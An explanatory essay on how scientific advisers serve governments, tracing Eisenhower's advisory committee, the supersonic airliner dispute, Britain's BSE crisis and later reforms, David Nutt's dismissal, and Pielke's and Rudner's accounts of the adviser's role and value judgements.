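# Scientific advisory systems in crises and lessons for advising governments on AI

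## What scientific advisers to governments do

Scientific advisers bring research evidence and expert judgement to the people who make public decisions. Ministers and presidents need this advice when a decision depends on facts they cannot check themselves, such as whether a cattle disease can infect people or how fast a new virus will spread. Advisers explain what researchers know and how sure they are. Politicians weigh that against cost, law and public opinion, and answer to voters for the result. *Principles and Structures of Science Advice* (Gluckman, Quirion et al., 2022) dates the first formal systems to the years after the Second World War, when governments mainly wanted help with defence. Since 2023, several governments have also set up bodies to advise them on artificial intelligence (AI), where private companies hold much of the expertise and data.

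Gluckman and colleagues divide the work into two tasks, synthesis and brokerage. Synthesis means gathering evidence from all the relevant disciplines and establishing what conclusions it supports. Brokerage is a conversation, often over many rounds, in which advisers and officials frame the question together and the advisers explain the evidence's implications and limits.

### The bodies that advise

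Most countries use several kinds of advisory body because each suits different questions and works at a different speed. *Models of science advice* (Müller, 2023) illustrates this with the example of a government that wants a strategy for its ocean economy.

| Body | Typical question | Typical answer | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual adviser | Does this ministry's draft strategy make scientific sense? | Oral advice or a briefing of 2–10 pages | At once to 1 week |
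| Advisory committee | Which elements should the strategy contain? | Report of 10–50 pages | 3–9 months |
| Academy | What are the options for a sustainable ocean economy? | Report of 20–80 pages | About 1 year |
| Scientific agency | Is it safe? | Assessment of 50–200 pages, plus databases | 1–2 years, with constant monitoring |

An individual adviser, often called a chief scientific adviser, is an official who brings scientific evidence to a head of government, a cabinet or a ministry. In the UK, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser (GCSA) advises the prime minister and cabinet and leads a network of advisers in the ministries. An individual adviser can be reached at any hour and speak in confidence, but is an expert in only one or two fields and has to know whom to ask about the rest. Some governments also worry about giving one person's advice too much weight. The European Commission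 abolished its single chief adviser post after one presidential term and appointed a group of seven advisers instead.

A standing committee consists of outside experts who meet a few times a year on a fixed subject. The UK has more than 70 scientific committees and councils, according to *Scientific Advisory Group on Emergencies (SAGE)*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank. The best-known American example is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), whose part-time outside members are appointed by the president. Committees are cheap and offer a range of opinion, but they have little staff of their own. Their advice rarely binds anyone, but the health secretary for England must by law carry out the recommendations of the UK's vaccination committee as far as is reasonably practicable.

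The UK government convenes the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) for a particular emergency. SAGE has no standing members; the GCSA usually chairs it and chooses experts suited to the emergency. To save time, its guidelines make the members of existing standing committees the starting point for each new group. SAGE reports to COBR, the committee of ministers and officials that directs the response to a crisis. It first met in 2009, over swine flu.

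Academies are self-governing bodies of eminent scientists. The 1863 charter of the US National Academy of Sciences obliges it to investigate any scientific subject when a government department asks. In *Summary of Science Advisory Organizations*, an appendix to their book *Advice and Dissent*, Primack and von Hippel (1974) counted more than 6,000 scientists and engineers on nearly a thousand of the Academy's committees. An academy's reputation gives its reports authority, but few academies work fast enough for an acute crisis or have the daily contact with officials that brokerage requires.

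Scientific agencies both advise and act. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks diseases, investigates outbreaks and issues the guidance that states, doctors and the public use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines, vaccines and medical devices companies may sell in the United States, and it oversees the safety of most food. It consults outside committees on difficult cases but does not have to follow their votes. Both agencies belong to the Department of Health and Human Services, whose head is a political appointee. Because the agencies act on their scientists' findings, anyone who wants a different decision has a reason to press the scientists to change those findings.

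### Two kinds of advice and three terms

All these bodies may use science to advise on decisions about other matters, such as a vaccine or an aircraft. Some also advise on policy for science, including how much the government should spend on research and in which fields. PCAST does both. Combining the two roles is convenient because the same people understand both subjects, but a scientist who has asked the treasury to fund laboratories may look like a lobbyist when later assessing a weapon.

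Advice has influence when it changes a decision or the range of options that decision-makers consider. Access to decision-makers makes influence possible but does not guarantee it. A leader's agreement with advisers is also weak evidence of influence, because the leader may welcome experts who favour what he or she already wanted. The best evidence is a comparison of what the leader intended before and after hearing the advice. Often nobody can make that comparison, because informal conversation leaves few records and, as Gluckman and colleagues observe, frequently counts for more than formal reports.

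Advisers are independent to the degree that they can choose evidence, reach a conclusion and state it without control by those who receive the advice or stand to gain from it. Outsiders can check whether advisers may take up a question unasked, whether they serve as individuals or as delegates, and whether they can draw on more than one source of data. Advisers who are free from government control may still be tied to industry. In the early 1970s the Defense Science Board, which advised the US defence secretary, drew its 24 members mainly from defence-related companies. Independence can also reduce advisers' access to government. Müller notes that a ministry's in-house scientists see confidential files and deliver on time, but may soften an inconvenient message.

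Scientific advice is politicised when political aims, rather than evidence, determine what advisers conclude, who may advise, or how others present the advice. In a crude example from the 1970s, the US Department of Energy reportedly sent a study of energy resources back to its team several times in search of a more acceptable answer, and finally had it taken off library shelves, according to *Science, Politics, and U.S. Democracy* in Issues in Science and Technology. Scientists also politicise advice when they present a political preference as a finding. A minister who hears the evidence and openly rejects a course of action as too expensive is not politicising the advice.

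The boundary is still blurred. Skolnikoff and Brooks (1975), in *Science Advice in the White House?*, argue that scientists who advise on policy have biases like anyone else, and that these biases can affect their advice more when the technical answer is less certain. They still think it is worth trying to be objective, because some part of nearly every problem can be checked. Both had worked in the White House advisory system whose rise and fall they were explaining.

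### Eisenhower's committee

That system became powerful because the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik on 4 October 1957. President Truman had created a Science Advisory Committee in 1951 but never sought its advice, and its members nearly resigned together. Eleven days after the launch, President Eisenhower called the committee in. *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik* (Rigden, 2007), which draws on the minutes, describes how the chairman, the physicist I. I. Rabi, urged Eisenhower to appoint a science adviser, and how James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a committee to support the adviser. Killian had the job by 7 November, and the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) existed by 1 December.

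PSAC grew to eighteen scientists and engineers who met for two days a month, with several hundred more on its specialist panels. Its main role was to give the president a second opinion from people with no programme to defend, as a check on departments that had programmes of their own. The president had less need of it for information. As Primack and von Hippel point out in *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* (1974), a president facing a major decision usually has plenty of that from technical staff.

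For example, Eisenhower wanted a treaty to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, but had heard only objections from the head of the Atomic Energy Commission and the weapons physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe then studied whether the United States could detect Soviet tests, how the two arsenals compared, and what a ban would do to American weapons laboratories. The President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) recommended a halt in principle, with one member dissenting. Simmons (1975), in *Presidential Science Advice*, a memo now in President Ford's library, credits the panel's work with leading to Eisenhower's 1959 proposal to confine tests underground. The scientists' influence was real but limited, since they gave Eisenhower a technical answer to opponents of a treaty he already wanted.

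The science adviser's position weakened well before Nixon. Under Kennedy, a larger National Security Council staff reduced the adviser's direct access on defence. Johnson's adviser, Donald Hornig, had almost no access to him and wrote memos so long that the president's staff attached summaries. Hornig also tried to shield basic research from wartime budget cuts, and so lost credibility with the White House, which came to suspect him of lobbying for scientists. PSAC had moved on to food, energy and pollution. Skolnikoff and Brooks write that PSAC or its supporting office foresaw almost every crisis of the 1970s in a report, but that most of these reports had little effect because the scientists did not work out what the problems would mean for the economy or for a president.

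### One question from commission to decision

PSAC suffered its worst damage over whether the federal government should keep funding a supersonic airliner. Kennedy had committed the country to the project in 1963, largely to keep up with Britain and France. *The Supersonic Transport*, another part of Primack and von Hippel's book (1974), covers the case in enough detail to show each stage that advice normally passes through: commission, evidence, synthesis, delivery, decision and public explanation.

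A commission is a formal question that a government puts to an advisory body. Early in 1969 President Nixon commissioned two reviews, one from a committee of senior officials and one from a panel of outside experts under Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist and PSAC member. Governments often ask too narrowly or too late, and advisers who may only answer ministers' questions cannot correct this. The UK's Government Office for Science, which runs SAGE's secretariat, told the country's Covid-19 Inquiry that SAGE can raise matters without a commission, so it does not depend on ministers knowing what to ask. Nixon's questions were broad enough, but they came six years into the project, when the aviation regulator, Boeing and the senators from Boeing's home state all had a stake in it.

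In 1964 the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, had already tested how people reacted to sonic booms by subjecting Oklahoma City to eight a day for five months. Only 73 per cent of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with the booms, more than 15,000 people complained, and almost 5,000 claimed for damage such as broken glass. The agency also managed the supersonic airliner project, and it kept basing many of its market forecasts on supersonic flights over land. Advisers have the weakest evidence when those who hold it want a particular answer, or when nobody has collected it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, found that systems for gathering and sharing data in time were inadequate during the COVID-19 pandemic.

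Synthesis went better. The officials divided into panels, which doubted that the aircraft could compete with ordinary jets and concluded that a very high percentage of the people under its path would find the booms intolerable. Garwin's panel recommended that the government withdraw its support. A synthesis can mislead by understating disagreement, as can any consensus statement (a single written view that sums up an advisory group's discussion). Here, though, the two reviews had separately reached much the same view.

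Both reports reached Nixon within months. Hornig's memos had failed at delivery, and staff who condense advice into briefs, as SAGE's secretariat does for ministers, can lose a caveat at that stage. Nothing suggests that Nixon misunderstood the reports. On 23 September 1969 he decided to continue because he wanted the United States to go on leading the world in air transport. Advisers are not entitled to have their advice followed, and a president may properly weigh national prestige.

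The advisory process broke down when the administration explained itself to the public. It tried to keep the unfavourable reports confidential. William Magruder, who ran the project, then declared that there was no evidence of likely significant harm to the environment, and called this the considered opinion of the government's scientific authorities. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, who had privately opposed the subsidy, now defended it and told a congressman, "I am a soldier." Primack and von Hippel describe a similar case in *Invoking the Experts* (1974). A senior Pentagon official cited a committee's report in support of a missile-defence system, and Sidney Drell, who had sat on the committee, objected that it had made no such recommendation.

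### Dissent, abolition and PCAST

After DuBridge mentioned the Garwin report in public, congressional committees invited Garwin, its chairman, to testify. He told them that the aircraft would make as much noise at an airport as fifty jumbo jets taking off together. *Remembering Richard Garwin* (Holdren, Jeanloz and von Hippel, 2025) quotes his defence of speaking out, in which he compared himself to a lawyer with many clients, who may serve a second client so long as he does not use what he learned in confidence from the first. The report stayed secret until long after the debate.

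The Senate voted against the funding in December 1970, and Congress ended the project in 1971. It is hard to say how much Garwin contributed to that outcome. The officials' review had become public in 1969 but changed hardly any votes. Between its release and the Senate vote, a citizens' league against the sonic boom, which the physicist William Shurcliff ran from home in his spare time, joined with environmental groups to make the aircraft an election issue. Primack and von Hippel, who admire the dissenters, give Shurcliff more credit than anyone else for keeping supersonic airliners from flying over the United States. Garwin's testimony probably mattered because a public campaign could use it.

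In January 1973, just after his second inauguration, Nixon abolished PSAC and its supporting office. Holdren and colleagues present this as his response to Garwin's dissent. Rigden also blames the quarrels over the airliner and missile defence, though he wrongly says PSAC's chairman denounced the aircraft. Both chairmen of the period, DuBridge and Edward David, supported it in public. Simmons considers the scientists' public opposition the greatest difficulty of the later years, but also cites lost access, a scattered agenda, and rival staffs that had taken over PSAC's work. Simmons's account is more convincing, because a committee as useful to Nixon as PSAC had been to Eisenhower might have survived one disloyal member. By 1973 PSAC had little support in the White House, and the dissent gave Nixon a reason to abolish it.

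Skolnikoff and Brooks concluded that no law can create a close relationship between a president and an adviser. Congress could create an office, though, and in 1976 it established the Office of Science and Technology Policy, whose director needs the Senate's approval. The president decides whether to give the director the rank of assistant to the president, which can bring closer access. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2023), the directors under George W. Bush and in Donald Trump's first term did not have that rank. Presidents again had a council of outside scientists like PSAC from 1990, when George H. W. Bush created PCAST by executive order. Each president since has had to establish it again and choose its members.

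## The BSE crisis and the reform of British scientific advice, 1986 to 2010

Most of the rules that now govern scientific advice in Britain go back to bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease of cattle. The cause is a prion, a misfolded protein that makes normal proteins misfold. The disease spread because farmers fed their cattle meat-and-bone meal, which contained the remains of other animals. Vets at the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (MAFF) identified it in November 1986. An infected cow usually looks healthy for four or five years, so people had already been eating infected animals by then.

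MAFF's duty to help farmers prosper now conflicted with its duty to keep food safe. In the first half of 1987 it restricted what its vets could tell outsiders about the disease, partly to protect exports. It did not bring in the Department of Health to consider the risk to people until March 1988.

### A remote risk, with a caveat

In 1988 the government set up a working party of four under Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist. According to The Scientist, none of the four had active research experience of spongiform diseases. They also had almost no direct evidence, because the disease takes years to appear and experiments on it could not produce results in months. They reasoned from scrapie, a related disease that British sheep had carried for over 200 years with no sign that it infected people. If BSE was scrapie that had reached cattle through their feed, it would probably not spread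 beyond cattle, and beef would be as safe as lamb.

The comparison with scrapie was weak because nobody had shown that BSE behaved like scrapie, and a prion that has crossed from one species to another may infect animals that it could not infect before. In February 1989 the working party reported that BSE was "most unlikely" to have any implications for human health, but added that the implications would be "extremely serious" if this judgement was wrong. The report also predicted 17,000 to 20,000 cases in cattle, but Britain eventually confirmed more than 180,000.

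Some vaccines contained material from cattle, and senior scientists worried that these could pass BSE to people. Farmers Weekly's *Health Dept played down BSE threat* (1999) reports that Southwood later admitted his working party had played down this threat, because a stronger warning might have led people to refuse vaccines and die as a result. That danger was real, but readers of the report could not tell that the word "remote" was chosen partly to keep them calm.

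### How the caveat disappeared

Ministers dropped the caveat from their statements within a few weeks. The agriculture minister, John MacGregor, mentioned it when he presented the report to Parliament, although Hansard (1989), the official record of debates, has "serious" where the report had "extremely serious". On 4 April the Labour MP Ron Davies asked about the danger from cattle that were incubating BSE but did not yet look ill. The question mattered because the government was destroying only cattle with symptoms. The junior minister's entire answer in Hansard was that, according to the Southwood report, any implications for human health were most unlikely.

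In June MacGregor went further than Southwood had advised and announced a ban on eating the organs most likely to carry the disease, such as the brain and spinal cord. This was probably the most important protection the public received. Yet MacGregor again called the risk remote and, according to Hansard, described the next step as a matter of "extreme prudence". Without the caveat, the ban looked like a favour to nervous shoppers rather than a sensible response to a small chance of disaster, and slaughterhouses had little reason to apply it carefully. In 1995 inspectors were still finding pieces of spinal cord attached to carcasses that had been passed as fit to eat.

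In May 1990 vets found a spongiform disease in a pet cat. No cat was known to have caught scrapie, so the case cast doubt on the comparison between BSE and scrapie on which Southwood's group had relied. The government's chief medical officer still declared that everyone could eat beef safely, and MacGregor's successor, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. The chief veterinary officer, Keith Meldrum, had given Gummer the impression that the cat's disease probably had nothing to do with BSE.

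On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told the Commons that ten people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease. The Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC), which had advised on BSE since 1990, thought the most likely cause was exposure to BSE before the 1989 ban. The patients had come to light because Southwood's group had been uncertain enough to recommend watching for unusual cases. The new disease, variant CJD, has killed 178 people in the UK, many of them young. The authorities slaughtered more than four million cattle, and some countries refused British beef until as late as 2019.

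Perhaps not many of those people would have lived even if ministers had kept repeating the caveat, because much of the infection probably took place before Southwood reported. In his own reflections, *'Too secret...too late'*, Southwood doubts that anyone will ever be certain whether lax enforcement after 1989 caused even one death. The damage to trust is easier to see, because the government had told the public for years that beef was safe and then told them that eating it had probably killed people.

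### What Phillips found

The Labour government elected in 1997 appointed a judge, Lord Phillips, to investigate with a former civil servant and a geneticist. The BSE Inquiry (2000) covered events up to the day of Dorrell's statement and published its report in 16 volumes on 26 October 2000. Phillips concluded that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials sincerely believed that the risk was remote, so they put their effort into preventing an alarmist overreaction. Phillips called this campaign of reassurance a mistake. It left the public feeling betrayed in 1996, and people who had to enforce the precautions never learned why they mattered.

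Phillips's second complaint was secrecy. He argued that food scares grow when people suspect the government is withholding information, and that the public can respond sensibly to doubts that are shared openly. He wanted committees to publish their advice and their reasons, and not to understate risks for fear of causing alarm.

Phillips also criticised ministers and officials for using committees to shield policy from criticism, which let them present a decision as scientific advice even when it depended on costs or on what slaughterhouses could manage. Southwood's group had advised makers of baby food to leave out cattle offal but never properly explained why adults could go on eating it, and nobody in government pressed it for the reason. Phillips recommended that ministries keep enough in-house expertise to examine a committee's reasoning before relying on it.

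Some critics thought the Inquiry was far too lenient. The World Socialist Web Site (2000) complained that it had spent £27 million but blamed nobody for the crisis and had not criticised the food industry. The Socialist Party called the report a whitewash. It said the report was full of phrases such as "false reassurances" and "misled", yet accused nobody of lying and excused officials' actions as mistakes visible only "with hindsight".

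Both sources are partisan and overstate the case. Times Higher Education's *Following that Whitehall herd instinct* lists criticisms of named people, including Meldrum, who also failed to foresee how hard the offal ban would be to enforce. In a Commons debate in Hansard (2001), one speaker noted that the Inquiry had rejected evidence from two former cabinet ministers. The Inquiry made allowance for hindsight because its terms of reference required it to judge people by what they could have known at the time. The critics have a better argument about industry. Southwood himself thought MAFF had taken a "soft" line with it, and blamed this for the secrecy, the late start and the over-optimistic reading of scientific advice. Even so, the finding that nobody lied is not much comfort, because a government can dismiss liars, but sincere officials who are afraid of causing a panic will probably make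 the same mistake again.

### The reforms

Several of the reforms came before the Phillips report. The largest was the Food Standards Agency, which opened in April 2000 and took over food safety from MAFF, the ministry that looked after farmers. The agency's board meets in public, whereas MAFF had handled questions about food safety measures in private. On the day the Phillips report came out, the agency's chairman advised that no new food safety measures were immediately needed, and Hansard's *BSE Inquiry Report* (2000) records that he planned to discuss the Phillips report at the agency's next public meeting on BSE controls.

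The other changes concerned the way ministries obtained advice and what they did with it:

- **Guidelines on using scientific advice.** Robert May, then the GCSA, issued these in 1997. They told ministries to look for problems early, consult a wide range of experts, admit uncertainty and publish the evidence. Later GCSAs revised them, and the UK government's 2010 edition includes help with framing the question.
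- **A code of practice for scientific advisory committees.** From 2001 this covered matters such as publishing minutes, declaring members' interests and recording disagreement.
- **Open meetings and lay members.** SEAC and other committees let the public watch some of their meetings. Many committees also took on lay members, who could ask the simple questions that specialists tend to skip, such as why babies needed more protection than adults.
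- **Departmental chief scientific advisers.** The Ministry of Defence had long employed one. David King, who became GCSA in 2000, pressed the other ministries to do the same, which gave each of them somebody senior who could question a committee's reasoning.

None of this had the force of law, and a body outside the usual committee system could still work in private, as SAGE did in early 2020.

### Foot-and-mouth disease, 2001

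The first test came within four months of the Phillips report. On 20 February 2001 vets confirmed foot-and-mouth disease, which is highly infectious among cattle, sheep and pigs but rarely affects people. MAFF stopped livestock movements three days later, but dealers had already spread the infection to dozens of farms. On 11 March the agriculture minister, Nick Brown, insisted that the disease was under control.

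Outside scientists disagreed. Several university teams, including one led by the epidemiologist Roy Anderson, who had also advised on BSE, used the ministry's data to build mathematical models of the epidemic. The models differed in design, but the teams all concluded that the outbreak was still growing and that the ministry was killing infected herds too slowly. In late March King brought the modellers together in a group that advised the prime minister, Tony Blair. The government then adopted their main proposal, to slaughter animals on infected farms within 24 hours and on neighbouring farms within 48.

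This is unusually clear evidence of influence, because the government's position before the advice and the change that followed are both on record. It is harder to say whether the advice was right. New cases began to fall at about the time the faster slaughter started, and many vets argued that the epidemic had already passed its peak. They also objected that the models treated neighbouring farms as more alike than they were, when a vet who knew the land could see that a river or an empty field kept some herds safe. The modellers replied that there was no time to inspect each farm and that more animals would die if the slaughter was delayed. More than six million animals died in the end, many of them healthy.

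The reforms had helped only partly. King could put independent scientists in front of the prime minister, and they did not soften bad news. But he had to assemble his group five weeks into the epidemic because the new codes covered standing committees and made little provision for emergencies. Farming interests also remained powerful. The government prepared to vaccinate cattle in the worst-hit areas but dropped the plan when farmers' leaders and food companies would not support it. In June, Blair abolished MAFF and moved its work to a new department for the environment, food and rural affairs.

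### The dismissal of David Nutt

After BSE, advisers were supposed to give their views openly, but the case of David Nutt showed how little protection they had if a minister disliked their advice. Nutt, a psychiatrist who studied the effects of drugs on the brain, chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs. Ministers must by law consult the council before changing a drug's legal class, which determines the penalties for possessing or selling it. In 2009, against the council's advice, the government moved cannabis to a higher class and refused to move ecstasy to a lower one.

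Nutt had already annoyed one home secretary, Jacqui Smith, with an article comparing the risks of ecstasy with those of horse riding. He then said in a lecture at King's College London that cannabis created only a "relatively small risk" of psychotic illness. Corbyn (2009), in *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary*, reports that Smith's successor, Alan Johnson, dismissed him on 30 October. Johnson wrote, "I cannot have public confusion between scientific advice and policy."

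Johnson had reason to object, because Nutt chaired an official body and was publicly disputing decisions that belonged to ministers. Johnson also called the comparison with horse riding a political point, not a scientific one, because few children in his constituency were in danger of falling off a horse and thousands were at risk from drugs. But that argument conflates the factual question of how often ecstasy or riding kills somebody with the policy question of whether the law should treat them alike. The Institute of Alcohol Studies' *Prof David Nutt sacked from Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs* defends the comparison because people tend to notice how bad a harm would be and overlook how likely it is. In the BSE crisis, by contrast, ministers were by April 1989 telling Parliament how unlikely harm was, but not how serious it would be.

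Two members of the council resigned within a week, and others followed. Johnson made one concession, a promise to write to the full council with his reasons if he rejected its advice again (Jones, *Scientific Advice and Government*). In January 2010 Nutt set up a rival Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs. Johnson had dismissed him to avoid confusion, but the public now had two drugs committees to listen to. The new committee was a counter-advisory body, meaning a group of experts that appoints itself to advise in public alongside or against the official one. It was expected to include the members who had resigned from the council (Science in Parliament, 2010).

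### The 2010 principles

Neither the guidelines nor the committee code prevented Johnson from dismissing Nutt, though both were in force. The Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Principles on the treatment of independent scientific advice provided to government* (2009) concluded that ministers needed their own code of conduct. The Commons science committee agreed that the rules should bind ministers and, in the UK Parliament's *Report on independent scientific advice to government* (2009), asked for them to be added to the Ministerial Code, the prime minister's rules for members of the government.

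In December 2009 the science minister, Lord Drayson, published a draft that called on the government and its advisers to "work together to reach a shared position", which would have made open disagreement look like misconduct. It also told both sides not to undermine "mutual trust". *Scientists protest against proposals on advisory group membership* (Dyer, 2010) describes objections from some of the country's most eminent scientists. *Don't undermine mutual trust, scientific advisers told* (Corbyn, 2010) reports that Drayson removed the "shared position" from the final text, published on 24 March 2010, but kept "mutual trust".

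The UK government's *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010) addresses several complaints about BSE and about Nutt. Advisers may speak to the press and publish their advice even when it conflicts with policy, as long as they make clear in what capacity they are speaking. Ministers should not reject advice before it is published. Before going against a committee on an important matter, they should normally meet its chair. They should then explain their reasons in public and represent the evidence accurately, which would have required a minister in April 1989 to mention Southwood's caveat.

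Scientists disagreed about whether the principles would have prevented Nutt's dismissal. Times Higher Education's *'Mutual trust' a matter of principle for scientists* reports that the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, considered them a "good framework", while the Campaign for Science and Engineering condemned the phrase about trust. The 40 scientists who had written to the government in February thought the phrase too subjective. Nutt told the Science Media Centre that trust has to be mutual, and that ministers had broken the principle with their own statements about cannabis and ecstasy. The objectors were probably right to see a risk in the phrase, because a later minister could claim to have lost trust in an adviser, much as Johnson had said he had lost confidence in Nutt, without showing that the adviser had got anything wrong.

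Under the Ministerial Code of May 2010, ministers were to have regard to the principles. An adviser with a complaint takes it to the department's chief scientific adviser, who can refer a serious case to the GCSA. Both are civil servants, whom the principles do not protect, so the people meant to defend an outside adviser against a minister are less free to speak than the adviser is.

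## Honest broker, issue advocate and boundary work: models of the adviser's role

Alan Johnson called David Nutt's comparison of ecstasy with horse riding a political point, and their dispute was partly about where science ends. Nutt had overstepped his role if the comparison was politics, but Johnson had punished him for a finding if it was science. Sociologists call such arguments boundary work, which means drawing a line between science and non-science, often to win or protect authority.

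Philosophers have never agreed on a feature that all science has and nothing else does. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, studied instead how scientists draw the line in practice, and found that they draw it differently depending on whom they are arguing against. For example, the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who wanted more public support for science, stressed that it deals in useful, observable facts when he argued against the clergy. He emphasized its abstract theory when he argued against engineers, who had built steam engines without much help from scientists.

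Gieryn's most recent case involved advice to government. In 1982 the Reagan administration was trying to keep American research from the Soviet military, and the Defense Department had blocked about 150 of the 626 papers at one optics conference. A National Academy of Sciences panel replied that basic research in universities had contributed very little to Soviet weapons, so the government should leave nearly all of it unrestricted. It also wrote that America's lead in technology depended on basic research, and hinted that the government should pay for more of it. The panel relied on the link between science and technology to support more funding, after playing down that link to oppose controls. Gieryn does not accuse the panel of bad faith, because science is both pure and applied.

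Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and technology, applied the idea to advisory committees. *The Fifth Branch*, first published in 1990, examines the experts who advise two American regulators, the FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency, on matters such as pesticides and food additives. They work with what she calls regulatory science, which has to meet the standards of both researchers and policy-makers, so opponents can attack it for failing either. In *Expertise and Regulatory Science* she sums up the book's main finding, that advisers and officials settle the boundary between science and policy in the course of giving advice, not in advance.

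A committee that declares the risk from a pesticide acceptable is making a judgement about society as well as chemistry. If the agency, the manufacturers and the courts all agree to call that judgement science, the decision gains an authority that officials alone could not give it. Ministers wanted the same authority when they cited the Southwood report on BSE. Jasanoff's account explains well why governments value advisory committees, but it does little to help an adviser decide what to tell a minister.

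### Pielke's four roles

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist at the University of Colorado, wrote *The Honest Broker* (2007) to help scientists choose their role in policy and politics. Its opening chapter, *Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics*, describes a visitor who asks a local where to have dinner. The local can respond in four ways, and so can an adviser whose minister asks during an epidemic whether to close the schools.

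| Role | Where should I eat? | Should we close the schools? |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Hands over the government's dietary guidelines | Hands over a review of research on how children spread disease |
| Science arbiter | Answers the visitor's factual questions, like a hotel concierge | Estimates how far a month's closure would cut infections, if the minister asks |
| Issue advocate | Steers the visitor to one restaurant | Urges the minister to close them |
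| Honest broker | Describes the restaurants and lets the visitor choose | Compares closing all schools, closing them for older pupils only, and keeping them open with smaller classes, and gives the likely effects on infections, learning and parents' work |

These are ideal types, and Pielke doubts that the pure scientist exists, because people who pay for research expect it to be useful. He suggests choosing among the roles by asking whether the people concerned agree on what they value and whether the uncertainty is low.

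In *Values*, Pielke (2007) explains the adviser's possible roles with a thought experiment. Fifty people in an auditorium hear that a tornado is coming. They all want to live, so once they know where and when it will strike, they know whether to go down to the basement. The same people then have to decide whether their community should permit abortion, and no amount of information will make them agree. Pielke concludes that science plays a different part in the two decisions. When people share values and uncertainty is low, a pure scientist or an arbiter is enough. Otherwise the adviser has to choose between narrowing the options, as an advocate does, and clarifying or widening them, as a broker does.

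School closure early in an epidemic differs from the tornado example because researchers may not yet know how much children spread the disease, and people disagree about how much lost schooling they would accept to prevent a death. The arbiter's estimate would help the minister but could not settle whether to close schools.

Pielke's test would rule out simple arbitration for both BSE and cannabis, but the two cases differ in an important way. Almost everyone wanted safe beef, and the main difficulty was ignorance, which research could eventually remedy. The quarrel over cannabis was largely about values, and research will never settle how severely a home secretary should punish users. Pannell (2007), in *Tornado politics and abortion politics*, writes that science can help to resolve uncertainty "but not conflicting values".

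### Stealth issue advocacy

Pielke (2007), in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, calls advocacy a "noble role" in a democracy but objects to stealth issue advocacy, in which an expert argues for a policy while claiming only to report the science. An adviser who tells a minister "the science says schools must close" is doing this. Research can show that closure would reduce infections, but whether schools must close also depends on the value of the lost schooling.

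An expert may become an advocate without noticing. Pielke (2015), in *Five Modes of Science Engagement*, recalls a lunch with two members of the National Academy of Sciences who wanted only to improve public understanding of their subject, without taking sides. He thinks their intentions make no difference, because when each political side already has its own science, one of them will use whatever the expert says. This seems too strong, because it would make nearly any public statement about climate or vaccines a kind of advocacy, including a correct answer to a factual question.

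His account of the damage is more persuasive. *Devaluing Science*, a review of the book in The New Atlantis, gives the example of embryonic stem cell research. Supporters and opponents argued about which cells were medically more promising, but their real disagreement was about the moral status of an embryo. If people learn from such disputes that scientists' findings follow from their politics, they will discount sound findings too. Politicians encourage the habit of treating political questions as scientific ones, because a minister who is "following the science" does not have to defend a choice.

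The review also makes the good criticism that Pielke attributes too much of this to scientists' own choices. Under the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency has to regulate any pollutant it finds to endanger health, even if the required measures are impractical. Opponents of regulation therefore have to attack the finding, however carefully the scientists have chosen their role.

In March 2020 a team at Imperial College London concluded that suppressing COVID-19 was "the only viable strategy", and that effective suppression would require closing schools. The philosopher Jonathan Birch distinguishes "normatively light" advice, which recommends no particular policy, from "normatively heavy" advice, which does. He points out that the word "viable" contained a value judgement. The team had decided that preventing hospitals from collapsing mattered more than keeping schools open.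 By Pielke's definition this looks like stealth advocacy. Birch thinks it was reasonable in an emergency, but he also thinks advisers should tell ministers when they have made such a judgement, so that ministers can challenge it.

### How much evidence is enough

A science arbiter is supposed to answer factual questions without bringing in values. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that no scientist can do this. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

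A simple calculation shows how it applies to schools. Let *p* be the probability that closing them would greatly slow the epidemic. Let *A* be the extra harm of closing them if it would not, and *B* the extra harm of leaving them open if it would. The expected extra harm is (1 − *p*) × *A* from closing and *p* × *B* from staying open. Closing is therefore better when *p* is greater than *A* / (*A* + *B*). This threshold is 10 per cent if *B* is nine times as large as *A*, and 50 per cent if they are equal. An adviser who calls the evidence "sufficient" has implicitly chosen a threshold, and so has compared lost schooling with lost lives. Southwood's caveat about BSE mattered for the same reason. Without some idea of how serious the harm would be, nobody could tell whether a small risk called for action.

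One reply is that advisers should report *p* and let ministers, who answer to voters, supply *A* and *B*. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed this in 1956. Rudner had already objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 10 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that it is 10 per cent, and so has to decide whether the evidence for that hypothesis is good enough. But a weather forecaster can give odds on rain without first accepting a hypothesis about the odds. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that Rudner's critics were right about his original argument but defends his conclusion on the grounds that advisers have to express their beliefs in a form that policy-makers can use. If the form allows only "likely" and "unlikely", an adviser with a borderline case has to decide which mistake would be worse.

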